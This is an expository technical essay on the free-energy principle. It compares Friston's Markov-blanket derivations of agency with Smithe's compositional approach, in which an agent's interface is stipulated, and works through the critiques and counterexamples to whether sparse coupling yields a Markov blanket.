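# Stipulated interfaces and Markov-blanket derivations: two accounts of agents in the free-energy literature

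## What do the two approaches set out to do?

According to the free-energy principle, a physical system that keeps a recognisable form, with a suitable statistical boundary between it and its surroundings, behaves as if it were inferring what lies beyond that boundary. The neuroscientist Karl Friston began to develop the principle in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain and later extended it to anything that holds together over time. A newer and smaller body of work starts from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures map into one another and fit together. Toby St Clere Smithe is its main author on agents that perform inference. In this compositional work, the modeller first writes down an agent's inputs and outputs, then studies what happens when such agents connect.

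Both approaches need a way to decide which variables in a system make up the agent. Suppose someone has an equation for every quantity in a dish containing a living cell. Those equations determine everything that will happen, apart from chance, but they don't identify which variables belong to the cell and which belong to its surroundings.

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, studies a dish simple enough to simulate completely. Two chemicals spread and react over a square. A feedstock flows in everywhere, and an activator turns it into more activator and decays. Round spots of activator form, grow, split in two, and die when neighbouring spots use up their feedstock. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, the state of the dish is about two million numbers, and the two equations that govern it have no term for a spot. Pearson therefore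 had to define the spots by image processing. The procedure applied a threshold to the activator, placed one marker on each peak, drew a line wherever two spots touched, and rejoined spots that it had cut in half. These choices are sensible, but the equations don't determine them. A different procedure reduced one linear measure of the link between a spot's inside and its outside to about a third of its size, though it barely changed a more sensitive measure.

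Friston looks for the boundary between an agent and its surroundings in the equations that describe the system. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he argued that if the parts of a system affect one another only at short range, some parts will stand between others and screen them off from each other. On this account, the surface of a cell can be a boundary, but a candle flame has none, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. Once there is a boundary, an agent that makes inferences is supposed to follow from it.

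In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe (2024) stipulates an interface for every agent's model rather than searching for a boundary. The interface specifies the outputs the agent can show and the inputs it can receive. The inputs may depend on what the agent is currently doing. For example, a person with closed eyes receives different sense-data from a person with open ones. The motive is partly practical. Smithe asks how to model an agent as it gets on a bicycle, which changes what it can sense and do, and finds no standard answer in existing active-inference models. Smithe also describes the interface as an abstraction of Friston's boundary, which makes the two sound closer than they are. A modeller writes down an interface, whereas Friston's boundary is a fact about probabilities that may or may not hold of a given system.

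### Noise, long-run densities and blankets

The search for a boundary begins with a stochastic differential equation,

ẋ = f(x) + ω.

Here x lists all the variables of the system and ẋ their rates of change. The drift f gives the average motion from each state, and ω is random noise. Over a long time, many such systems settle into a steady pattern of how often they visit different states, which the stationary density p\*(x) describes. A marble in a constantly shaken bowl spends most of its time near the bottom, so its density peaks there. Friston assumes that the system is ergodic, meaning that averages over time converge, so one can read p\*(x) as the share of time the system spends near x.

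Friston then sorts the variables into four groups: external states η, sensory states s, active states a and internal states μ. In the dish, η would be the surrounding fluid and μ the inside of the cell. The membrane would supply s, through which the fluid affects the inside, and a, through which the inside affects the fluid. The statistical requirement is conditional independence:

p(μ, η | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) p(η | s, a).

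Together, s and a form a Markov blanket when someone who knows both learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

The term "Markov blanket" comes from Judea Pearl's work of the 1980s on directed networks, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, gives a small example with letters for nodes; this version uses everyday names. Rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, wet grass makes the path slippery, and rain also fills the gutter. Pearl's blanket for a node consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The blanket for the grass is the rain, the sprinkler and the path. Once those three are known, the state of the gutter gives no further information about the grass. The sprinkler's blanket is the grass and the rain.

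The rain belongs to the sprinkler's Markov blanket even though neither affects the other. Once someone sees wet grass, learning that it has not rained makes the sprinkler the likely cause. Fixing a common effect, which statisticians call a collider, makes its causes dependent. Pearson tested the flow of the two chemicals across each spot's edge as a candidate blanket. If the flow were a blanket, knowing it would remove the dependence between the activator inside the spot and the activator just outside. Instead the dependence rose from 0.075 to 0.130 nats (the natural unit of information), because flow across an edge depends on the concentrations on both sides, just as wet grass depends on both rain and sprinkler. Knowing the concentrations at the edge itself lowered the dependence, but only by about a fifth. The result does not rule out every blanket, since Pearson compared averages at single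 moments in a simulation without noise and found that a thick band of the surrounding field does screen off the spot. It does mean that a thing's visible edge and its Markov blanket can be different sets of variables.

In the garden network, the blanket changed when the chosen node changed. Bruineberg and colleagues emphasize this dependence, since someone has to label a node "internal" before there is a blanket to identify. Pearl's networks also contain no loops, whereas a cell and its fluid act on each other continually, so applying the idea to a real cell takes further assumptions.

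### Inference and free energy

Bayesian inference is the rule for revising a belief about a hidden cause h after an observation o:

p(h | o) = p(o | h) p(h) / p(o).

de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, illustrates it with a medical test. A disease affects 1% of people; the test catches 95% of the sick and correctly clears 85% of the healthy. A patient who tests positive has only about a 6% chance of being ill, since the healthy far outnumber the sick and 15% of them test positive too. The top line of the formula, p(o | h) p(h), is a joint distribution over causes and observations. Modellers call it a generative model, because it describes how causes produce what one observes. Smithe (2021), in *Compositional Active Inference I*, defines it equivalently as a prior belief paired with a channel, a rule that assigns to each cause a probability distribution over observations.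 All inference is relative to such a model. With a different prevalence, 6% would be the wrong answer.

The bottom line, p(o), is where the trouble lies, because it sums over every possible cause. de Vries points out that a model with 80 parameters, each with ten possible values, would need 10⁸⁰ terms. Variational inference avoids the sum. One picks a belief q(h) from a manageable family and improves it by lowering a score, the variational free energy:

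F = −ln p(o) + D_KL[ q(h) ‖ p(h | o) ].

The term −ln p(o) is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the observation has a low probability under the model. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals the exact Bayesian answer and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than the surprise. One can calculate F without the exact answer, because an equivalent form uses only q and the generative model.

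In the medical test example, a positive result has probability 0.158, so its surprise is about 1.85 nats. A doctor who correctly puts the patient's risk at 6% has a free energy equal to that surprise. A doctor who mistakes the test's 95% sensitivity for the patient's risk has a free energy of about 4.32 nats. Correcting this belief can lower the free energy to 1.85 nats but no further. Action enters the theory here because getting below 1.85 requires someone to bring about a different observation.

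### A claim about nature and a way of building agents

The free-energy principle is the claim that a cell does, in a sense, do this, though nothing in the arithmetic implies it. The version de Vries sets out assumes noisy dynamics of the kind above, a steady state away from thermodynamic equilibrium, and a Markov blanket. In this derivation, internal and active states drift towards what is probable in the long run, and that drift is interpreted as lowering a free energy. De Vries concedes that the dynamics do not require this interpretation. Friston hedges similarly, writing that internal states will "appear" to infer.

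Active inference is a way of modelling or building agents. Someone chooses a generative model, decides what the agent can sense and do, and has it select beliefs and actions by minimising free energy. For example, de Vries sketches a team of football robots that sense through cameras and act by kicking. How well such robots play doesn't depend on whether a dish of chemicals has a Markov blanket. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, make the same distinction. They class active inference as a "process theory", which turns the abstract principle into an algorithm by fixing a model, a family of beliefs and an inference procedure.

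The literature does not always keep this distinction. De Vries also applies the name "active inference" to the physical process in the brain, and Smithe in 2021 treated the free-energy principle as a framework for active inference whose structures needed to be made precise. Some researchers have also tried to derive the principle without Friston's physics. De Vries reports a 2025 attempt by Beck and Ramstead, who started from a general rule for assigning probabilities under constraints but still had to assume a Markov blanket.

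### From 2013 to 2026

Millidge and colleagues divide the free-energy principle's history into two phases. In the first, Friston and co-workers argued heuristically in 2006 that living things must keep their states within bounds, and that lowering free energy is a feasible way to do it. The second phase introduced the Markov blanket, most notably in *Life as we know it*. The older argument was that whatever fails to minimise free energy cannot exist. Friston found this somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy. Friston's long 2019 monograph refined the mathematics.

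Technical criticism came quickly. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that different papers had used non-equivalent definitions of the blanket, and gave counterexamples to steps in the derivation. Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that year. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined linear systems and found that blankets are not generic in them. Defenders of the principle responded in spring 2022. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that the critics had found an ambiguity in the equations but disputed their treatment of free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, conceded more, calling the critics' derivations largely correct on two points but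 denying that they were fatal. Sakthivadivel also conjectured that a version of the principle about whole paths through time would do better than one about states.

The compositional work began during this dispute but mostly apart from it. Smithe (2021), in *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics*, a paper for a 2020 conference, proved that Bayesian updates compose, so one can invert a chain of models by inverting each link and combining the results. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, proposed a general framework for processes that interact in both directions with an environment and a controller, with learning algorithms and games as examples. *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021) covered the statistics. Smithe (2022), in its sequel, *Compositional Active Inference II*, added the dynamics by introducing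 rules that turn a statistical problem into a dynamical system that solves it. Smithe (2022), in *Polynomial Life*, treated the boundary of a body as an interface and left a formal version of the free-energy principle as a goal. The longer *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022) came out a month later, and *Structured Active Inference* followed in 2024. Work on dynamical systems of this type continues in *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026).

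Smithe did not set out to refute Friston. The reason to compare the two approaches comes from Friston's critics Biehl and colleagues, who note that their objections do not apply to any approach in which the free-energy-minimising agent is "assumed a priori". A declared interface looks like such an assumption. Half of the question is whether it avoids the faults in the derivation, or whether some of them return once the declared agent is supposed to infer something about a real environment.

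Friston set out to explain why there are agents at all, and held that biological self-organisation is almost inevitable wherever interactions are local. A modeller who begins by writing down the interface gives up that explanation. How much is lost depends on how much the derivation explained. There is already some reason to doubt that it explained much, since Millidge and colleagues observe that the theory assumes as an axiom that a steady state exists and is not usually concerned with how a system reaches it.

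## How does the free-energy principle get an agent from a Markov blanket?

Even if we grant Friston the steady state and a boundary, the derivation still has to get from a pattern of probabilities to something that perceives and acts. Friston published one way of doing this in 2013. Between 2019 and 2021, he and several collaborators published another, which keeps the same vocabulary but attaches beliefs to a different quantity. Both start from a piece of mathematics that has nothing to do with agents.

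### Drift and density

Take a single variable x that noise pushes about, and suppose it has settled into a long-run density p\*(x). Two processes move probability along the line. The drift f carries it at a rate f p\*. The noise spreads it from crowded regions into emptier ones, at a rate that depends on the strength of the noise, Γ, and on the slope of p\*. In a steady state the two must cancel at every point, or probability would pile up on one side. So f p\* = Γ dp\*/dx, and dividing by p\* gives

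f(x) = Γ d ln p\*(x)/dx.

The drift points in the direction in which the logarithm of the density increases, and is just strong enough to balance the spreading caused by noise. If p\* is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then f(x) = −Γx, a pull towards the centre that grows with distance. A noisier system needs a stronger pull to keep the same density.

With several variables, exact cancellation is no longer necessary. Probability can circulate, provided that as much flows into every region as flows out. The formula becomes

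f(x) = (Γ + R) ∇ ln p\*(x).

Here ∇ ln p\* is the vector of slopes of the log density, and it points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. Γ is now a matrix, equal to half the covariance of the noise, and its term pushes the system towards more probable states. R is an antisymmetric matrix, so swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. This makes R∇ ln p\* perpendicular to ∇ ln p\*, so this part of the motion, called the solenoidal flow, runs along contours of equal probability. Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path.

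Suppose two independent variables each have the bell curve above, Γ is the identity matrix, and R has off-diagonal entries of 3 and −3. At the point (1, 0), the slope of the log density is (−1, 0). The Γ term moves the system straight towards the peak at speed 1, while the R term moves it sideways at speed 3. If the entries in R were 30 and −30 instead, the system would circle ten times as fast, but p\* would stay the same. You therefore can't infer R from a record of how often the system visits each state, however long the record is.

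Millidge and colleagues give the everyday example of a cup of coffee that someone keeps stirring after the cream has mixed evenly. The concentrations no longer change, but the liquid still moves in a definite direction and the stirring uses energy. Living things resemble the stirred cup more than a still one, which is why researchers use the term *nonequilibrium* steady state.

Friston treats Γ and R as constant in his derivations, and says in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019) that this is for simplicity. If the matrices vary from state to state, the formula needs extra terms. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues prove the version with those terms in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021). They also prove the converse, that any drift of this form has p\* as a steady state. The rewriting therefore needs no further assumptions for noisy systems of this kind,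 and it isn't specific to agents, since it would apply equally to a model of traffic.

### The 2013 version

*Life as we know it* adds the boundary by restricting the equations of motion. Under this restriction, called the sparse-coupling condition, the rates of change of μ and a do not depend on η, and those of η and s do not depend on μ. For example, what happens inside a cell at a given instant depends on the inside and the membrane, not directly on the fluid a millimetre away.

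The internal drift f_μ(s, a, μ) contains no η, yet the drift formula sets it equal to an expression built from the slopes of ln p\*(η, s, a, μ), which does contain η. Friston finds this remarkable because the internal and active states behave "as if they know where they are" among external states that do not directly affect them.

The explanation is an average. Since the left-hand side doesn't depend on η, one can average both sides over η, weighting each value by p\*(η | s, a, μ), and leave the left-hand side unchanged. On the right, the averaging turns the slopes of ln p\*(η, s, a, μ) into slopes of ln p\*(s, a, μ), and the slopes in the η direction average to zero. What remains is

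f_μ = [(Γ_μμ + R_μμ)∇_μ + R_μs∇_s + R_μa∇_a] ln p\*(s, a, μ),

with a similar equation for f_a. The subscripts pick out blocks of the matrices, so that R_μs, for instance, links the motion of the internal states to slopes in the sensory direction.

The weights in the average come from the density p\*(η | s, a, μ), which is a Bayesian posterior. It describes what an ideal statistician would believe about the fluid after measuring everything else. Friston infers that internal states will appear to respond to their senses on the basis of posterior beliefs. At this stage the claim has little content, because the posterior is used only to take the average and doesn't appear in the resulting equation for f_μ, which contains only s, a and μ.

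Next, Friston keeps only the terms in which each group of variables follows its own slope:

f_μ = (Γ_μμ + R_μμ)∇_μ ln p\*(s, a, μ)

f_a = (Γ_aa + R_aa)∇_a ln p\*(s, a, μ).

This removes R_μs and R_as, which link the sensory surface to the states behind it, and the terms that link μ and a. Physically, it rules out circulation between the groups, such as a cycle in which a membrane voltage and a concentration inside the cell keep driving changes in each other. The 2013 paper gives no argument for the omission. Biehl and colleagues identified it as an unstated assumption and gave a counterexample.

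So far nothing in the system represents anything. Friston now introduces a belief density q(η | μ), which assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over external states. One might pair each level of some enzyme in the cell with a bell curve over the amount of sugar outside. The free energy is then

F(s, a, μ) = −ln p\*(s, a, μ) + D_KL[ q(η | μ) ‖ p\*(η | s, a, μ) ].

This has the same form as the doctor's free energy in the medical test, with two changes. First, the system's own long-run density p\* serves as the generative model, rather than one that someone wrote down. Second, the "observation" whose surprise appears in the first term includes the internal state μ along with the blanket.

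The free energy lemma, the central claim of the 2013 paper, is that the motion of internal and active states descends this quantity:

f_μ = −(Γ_μμ + R_μμ)∇_μ F

f_a = −(Γ_aa + R_aa)∇_a F.

If we substitute the definition of F into the lemma, the surprise term reproduces the previous pair of equations exactly, so the lemma holds whenever the divergence has no slope in the μ and a directions. Friston argues in the opposite direction, inferring from the lemma that those slopes vanish, then that the divergence is at a minimum, and then that q equals the posterior. Biehl and colleagues dispute these inferences and give counterexamples to the lemma itself. The lemma does hold if q(η | μ) equals the posterior everywhere. The divergence is then zero, F is just the surprise, and the lemma restates the equations of motion in Bayesian language.

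In Friston's final, interpretive step, internal states that minimise F appear to have inferred the external states, because the beliefs they encode match the posterior. Active states also lower F, which is never less than surprise. In an ergodic system, the long-run average of surprise equals the entropy of s, a and μ, which measures how widely those variables spread. By keeping F low, action appears to limit that spread, so the cell's membrane and contents stay within the range that makes it a cell.

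### The later version

Da Costa trained as a mathematician before working with Friston. Da Costa's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), describes the free-energy principle of those years as a physicist's intuition that still lacked rigorous foundations. The later papers try to supply those foundations, and they begin from a different boundary, since Friston now starts from stationary independence (the blanket's conditional independence applied to p\*) rather than directly from a restriction on the equations of motion.

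Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2019), in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, give the compact derivation. Write b for the blanket states s and a together. For each b there is a most likely internal state, μ̂(b), and a most likely external state, η̂(b). Their example is vision. A given pattern of activity on the retina, with the eye at a given angle, goes with a most likely location for an object and a most likely pattern of activity in the visual cortex. Since both depend on b, one can often pair them directly, without mentioning b:

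σ(μ̂(b)) = η̂(b).

The function σ is the synchronisation map. Someone who knows σ and what the cortex typically does in a given situation can work out where the object typically is.

Beliefs now belong to μ̂(b), not to the current value of μ. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) compare this with the standard neuroscience practice of presenting a stimulus many times and averaging the recordings to find the brain's typical response.

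### The map in a small Gaussian case

Da Costa and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. Let η, b and μ be single numbers with the long-run density

p\*(η, b, μ) ∝ exp[ −(η² + b² + μ² + ηb + bμ) ].

There is no term containing ημ. Once b is fixed, the expression splits into a part with η and a part with μ, so b is a Markov blanket. (If b is free to vary, η and μ have a correlation of 1/3.) Completing the square in η² + ηb shows that, for a given b, the external state follows a bell curve with mean −b/2 and variance 1/2. The same goes for μ. Hence

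η̂(b) = −b/2, μ̂(b) = −b/2, σ(μ) = μ.

The map is this simple only because the example is symmetric. Halving the term bμ makes the internal state respond half as strongly to the blanket, so μ̂(b) becomes −b/4 and the map becomes σ(μ) = 2μ. Removing bμ makes μ̂(b) zero for every b, while η̂(b) still varies. No function can recover η̂(b) from a constant, so there is no synchronisation map, even though b is still a Markov blanket.

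In the symmetric case, Da Costa and colleagues let each internal state μ stand for a belief q_μ(η), a normal distribution with mean σ(μ) and the correct variance, 1/2. If b = 2, the exact posterior for η has mean −1. The mean internal state is also −1, and the belief it stands for matches the posterior exactly. But μ varies around −1 with a standard deviation of about 0.71. If μ is 0, the belief is centred on 0 and its divergence from the posterior is 1 nat. Averaged over the distribution of μ, the divergence is half a nat.

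The free energy in this example is, apart from a constant,

F(b, μ) = 2μ² + 2bμ + b².

At b = 2, free energy equals 4 when μ = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when μ = −1. For any given b, the average internal state minimises free energy but the actual state at any moment usually does not, so the inference is a property of the average state.

With more variables, the map can fail in subtler ways. Suppose the blanket has two components, b₁ and b₂, and the typical internal state depends only on their sum while the typical external state depends on their difference. The blanket states (1, −1) and (0, 0) then have the same typical internal state but different typical external states. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the Gaussian setting, σ exists exactly when no two blanket states are related in this way. If there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables, and their couplings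 take random values, σ exists with probability 1. This guarantee does not cover an eye that compresses many retinal patterns into one signal, though a map may still exist if the patterns it merges have the same typical cause.

Swapping η and μ also leaves the density above unchanged. Every calculation therefore also works with the roles reversed, and the environment infers the agent just as well as the agent infers the environment. Millidge and colleagues accept this and describe agent and environment as a duality in which each models the other. For a cell in a dish, this means that the fluid holds beliefs about the cell. Treating only the cell as the agent requires a further criterion.

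In applications the density is rarely known, so researchers estimate the map from data or simulations. *An elementary form of agency at planetary-scale* (2026) estimates it by regression and compares the external states the fitted map predicts with the most likely ones.

### From the map to perception and action

A correspondence between averages is not yet a process. Parr and colleagues supply the motion with the chain rule. As the blanket changes, η̂ and μ̂ both move, and σ fixes the ratio of their speeds. They take the motion of η̂ from the drift formula, as though the most likely external state moved like an ordinary one, and use σ to translate it into motion of μ̂. They also assume that the surprise is roughly quadratic near its minimum (the Laplace assumption), which makes each belief a bell curve. Under that assumption free energy and surprise differ only by a constant, so they have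 the same slopes. The result is

dμ̂/dt = −Γ_σ ∇_μ F(μ̂, b),

where Γ_σ is the external noise matrix rescaled by the map. They obtain the corresponding equation for active states directly from the drift, as in 2013.

Da Costa and colleagues make a weaker claim about motion and can prove more. They assume only that σ exists and that the system has the same Gaussian density, with a Markov blanket, at every moment. The underlying equations may be nonlinear and need not contain noise. These assumptions imply that μ̂(b) minimises F at each instant, as in the worked example. This result specifies where the average internal state lies, but not how any particular internal state gets there.

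In one of their simulations, with two external, two blanket and two internal variables, they started the system from a very improbable blanket state and followed it back to normal. Free energy, averaged over many runs, fell steadily, and in the run they plot, the predictions about the external states became accurate after about 100 time steps. In another simulation, which divided the blanket into one sensory and one active variable, the average free energy did not fall steadily. Solenoidal flow follows the contours of p\*, which differ from those of F, so it can temporarily increase F.

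Da Costa and colleagues attribute the overall fall in free energy to the fact that probable states have low free energy. This explanation is modest, because a system that returns from unusual states to its usual ones will show the fall whether or not anyone describes the return as learning.

Each sensory state also has an average active state, â(s), which likewise minimises free energy. If the active variable tends to be low when the sensory variable is high, â(s) looks like a correction. In the simulation that included an active variable, that variable rose in response to a sensory disturbance, with a short lag that the authors compare to a reaction time, and the sensory variable then fell. They show that the average internal and active states minimise a weighted distance from a set point, as an engineer's feedback controller does, and they extend the result to the PID controllers common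 in industry. The set point is the mean of p\* and the weights come from its covariance, so the goal that the system seems to pursue is the average of the states it already occupies.

How much "inference" means here depends on the choice of q. If q is stipulated to be the exact posterior, the divergence is zero and the inference is exact by definition. Millidge and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, admit that this may look like "a mathematical sleight of hand". Friston and colleagues add that it doesn't specify how internal states encode the posterior. If q is instead given a fixed form, usually a Gaussian, the encoding is explicit. But outside the Gaussian case, q matches the posterior only approximately, and the system follows the slopes of F only to the extent that the divergence stays constant from one typical state to the next. Friston and colleagues concede that nothing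 guarantees it will stay constant, and say the system can be read as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

### Two theories under one name

Biehl and colleagues argue that *Life as we know it* makes a different proposal from the later papers, which cite it as an earlier statement of the same result. The worked example supports this. The 2013 claim concerned the drift of the actual internal state, and the belief depended on that state. In the later version, the belief that matches the posterior belongs to μ̂(b), which is a function of the blanket. At b = 2, one can calculate that μ̂ = −1 from the density alone, without knowing the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues therefore doubt that the internal states, rather than the blanket, encode the belief. They also say that their counterexamples to the 2013 lemma do not apply to the newer one.

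In their reply, Friston and colleagues discount some of the criticisms for ignoring the averaging, and attribute the oversight to the critics' reliance on the heuristic arguments of 2013. This defends the later theory by distinguishing it from the earlier one, a distinction close to the point Biehl and colleagues were making.

The definition of the boundary has also changed. The 2013 derivation uses sparse coupling. Da Costa and colleagues use only stationary independence, and explicitly allow internal and external states to influence each other directly. Friston and colleagues require both conditions. They also exclude solenoidal flow between internal or active states and sensory or external states, but allow it between internal and active states because they think it may drive rhythms such as breathing. Da Costa's thesis defines the boundary over whole trajectories.

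The mathematics does not produce the boundary in any of these versions. The 2013 lemma takes the partition as given, and Friston's argument from short-range forces is not part of it. The 2020 reply is explicit that a thing is "defined stipulatively" in terms of a Markov blanket and that the steady state is also a stipulation. The Markov-blanket account therefore starts from an assumption, as does a modeller who declares an interface.

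The table sets out what each derivation assumes and what its authors conclude from it.

| | Friston, 2013 | Parr and colleagues | Da Costa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dynamics** | Ergodic system with noise; Γ and R constant | Noisy system at a steady state | Any process with the same Gaussian density at every moment |
| **Boundary** | Sparse coupling | Stationary independence; active states not directly influenced by η | Stationary independence |
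| **Solenoidal flow** | None between the groups of variables | None between the groups of variables | Unrestricted |
| **Belief depends on** | The current internal state μ | The most likely internal state given b | The average internal state given b |
| **Form of the belief** | Any density q(η given μ) | Bell curve, by the Laplace assumption | Bell curve with the posterior's variance |
| **Synchronisation map** | Not used | Must exist | Must exist; exact condition proved |
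| **Conclusion about perception** | The drift of μ descends F, and q equals the posterior | The most likely internal state descends F | The average internal state minimises F at each moment, and its belief equals the posterior |
| **Conclusion about action** | The drift of a descends F and limits the spread of s, a and μ | The drift of a descends F | The average active state given s minimises F, as a feedback controller would |

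## Does sparse coupling produce a Markov blanket?

Sparse coupling restricts which variables directly affect which others, whereas stationary independence restricts the long-run density p\*. Friston's argument from short-range forces is about coupling, so it explains where Markov blankets come from only if sparse coupling leads to stationary independence. Biehl and colleagues showed that neither property implies the other.

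### A four-variable counterexample

Their first example has one variable in each group:

η̇ = −η − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise

ṡ = −⅔η − s − ⅔a + noise

ȧ = −⅔s − a − ⅔μ + noise

μ̇ = −⅔s − ⅔a − μ + noise

Without coupling or noise, each variable decays towards zero at rate 1. Every influence that sparse coupling permits is present, each with strength −2/3. The four noise terms are independent and equally strong (Γ is the identity matrix). The first two equations contain no μ and the last two contain no η, so the system satisfies the sparse-coupling condition exactly.

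Because the equations are linear, the long-run density is Gaussian:

p\* ∝ exp[ −(118η² + 137s² + 137a² + 118μ² + 127ηs + 127aμ + 93ηa + 93sμ + 206sa − 36ημ)/255 ].

In Da Costa and colleagues' three-variable example, b was a blanket because the exponent had no term in ημ. This exponent contains the term −36ημ whatever the values of s and a. The density therefore doesn't split into a part for η and a part for μ, so s and a are not a Markov blanket.

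The precision matrix U, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix, gives the size of the failure. In a Gaussian, an entry of U is zero exactly when the two variables concerned are independent given all the others. Here U_ημ is −36/255, or −12/85, while U_ηη and U_μμ are both 236/255. The partial correlation, meaning the correlation between η and μ that remains once s and a are known, is

−U_ημ / √(U_ηη U_μμ) = 36/236 ≈ 0.15.

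If s and a are both known to be zero, learning that η is 1 should change the best guess of μ from 0 to 0.15. This dependence is weak, reducing the variance of the guess by only about 2% and amounting to 0.012 nats of information. But the derivations assume that it is exactly zero, and this system's wiring is not unusual.

The converse example uses influences of −1/2 instead of −2/3 and adds weak direct links, with strength c ≈ −0.08, in the four places where sparse coupling forbids them. η and μ then affect each other directly, yet U_ημ is zero and s and a form a blanket. Removing the weak links raises the partial correlation between η and μ to about 0.10, because the direct influence between inside and outside was cancelling a dependence that had another source. This contradicts Friston's 2019 claim that a system with a blanket at steady state must have flows that depend only on certain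 states.

### What the boundary's present state leaves out

The dependence comes from the history of a shared influence. Suppose the same sun warms a stone wall and a pond all day, and the sky is overcast at six in the evening. You can infer little about the afternoon from the evening sky, so if the wall feels warm, you should expect the pond to be warm too. If you had a record of the whole day's sunshine, you would learn almost nothing more about the pond by touching the wall.

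The same thing happens in a system small enough to solve by hand. In this system, s fluctuates on its own and drives both η and μ with strength 1, with the same decay rate and noise as before. The correlation between η and μ is then 1/3. Conditioning on the present value of s lowers the correlation to 1/5. It doesn't fall to zero because η and μ also depend on earlier values of s, which the present value doesn't fully determine.

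*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* gives a formula for this effect when couplings are weak. With one variable per group and unit noise,

U_ημ ≈ −¼ (c_ηs c_μs + c_ηa c_μa),

where c_ηs is the strength with which s drives η, and so on. Each product pairs two effects of a common cause. The general expansion also has terms for common effects, such as a boundary variable that η and μ both push, which would make them dependent in the way that wet grass links rain and sprinkler. Sparse coupling removes those terms, since μ can't act on s and η can't act on a. It doesn't remove the common causes. In the four-variable example the formula gives −0.22, against an exact value of −0.14. The sign is right and the size is rough, because a coupling of 2/3 is not weak.

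### Independence of histories

If the problem is that the boundary's past is missing, we can try to put it back. Divide time into short steps. Because the noise terms are independent, the probability of the next state, given the present one, is a product of four factors, one for each variable. Under sparse coupling, the factors for η and s involve only η, s and a, while those for a and μ involve only s, a and μ. Multiplying over all the steps and taking logarithms gives, for a whole trajectory,

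ln P = ln p(start) + A(history of η, s, a) + B(history of s, a, μ).

No term in A or B contains both η and μ. If the starting density factors in the same way, the history of η is independent of the history of μ given the histories of s and a. The argument doesn't require linear equations or a steady state, but it does require independent noise. If one random disturbance, such as a change in temperature, affected both the fluid and the inside of a cell, the two would be dependent even given the full history of the membrane.

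The condition on the starting density fails if the four-variable system starts from its own long-run density, because η and μ are then already dependent given s and a. But this dependence fades as the record of s and a gets longer. We can calculate how fast with the Kalman–Bucy filter, a standard method for estimating hidden variables from a continuous record. The partial correlation between the current η and μ is 0.15 if we know only the present s and a, about 0.016 with a record one time unit long, and about 0.0015 with a record of two units. One unit is the time in which a variable left to itself decays to 37% of its starting value.

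Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, call these two kinds of boundary time-synchronous and time-unrolled Markov blankets. A time-synchronous blanket consists of the present s and a. They argue that there is rarely a reason to assume such a blanket exists and often a reason to assume it doesn't. A time-unrolled blanket consists of the sensorimotor history, which they find does separate inside from outside under mild assumptions. "Unrolled" means the diagram has a separate node for each variable at each moment. Every arrow then points forward in time, so the diagram has no loops and Pearl's rules apply. An earlier value of s has arrows to later values of both η and μ, and knowing only the latest s doesn't block this path between them.

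A full history is awkward to use as a boundary because it grows without limit. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) use summaries of the past in their work on "causal blankets". They treat two past trajectories as equivalent if both give the same predictions about the future, and keep only the class the past belongs to. In the four-variable system, once the starting point no longer matters, the summary needs only two numbers, the best estimates of η and μ from the record so far. Given these estimates, the actual η and μ are independent.

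However, defenders of the free-energy principle can't simply substitute histories into the later derivation, because its synchronisation map depends on the *present* value of b. The present-state definition also remains in use. The 2025 review *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* describes the blanket as a set of states rather than histories.

### How rare are exact blankets?

Sparse coupling does give a blanket in one large class of systems, those at thermal equilibrium, where every process runs equally often in both directions. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) explains why. The long-run density of such a system depends on an energy. If the inside and outside don't interact directly, this energy is the sum of a part for the inside and boundary and a part for the outside and boundary, so the density factorises.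 In the linear case with equal noise, equilibrium means that each influence has an equal influence in return. The precision matrix is then the drift matrix with its signs reversed, so a missing coupling is a zero in U.

The evidence is less favourable for systems away from equilibrium, which include living things. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* assumes sparse coupling and examines when the other requirements hold in linear systems with weak couplings and equal noise on each variable. To first order in the couplings, every such system has a blanket. At second order, the common-cause terms appear, and there is a blanket only if they cancel or vanish. They vanish in a one-way loop (η → s → μ → a → η), because no boundary variable drives both sides, and in a chain where only neighbours interact. With stronger couplings, even these arrangements generally lose their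 blankets unless the couplings are perfectly symmetric.

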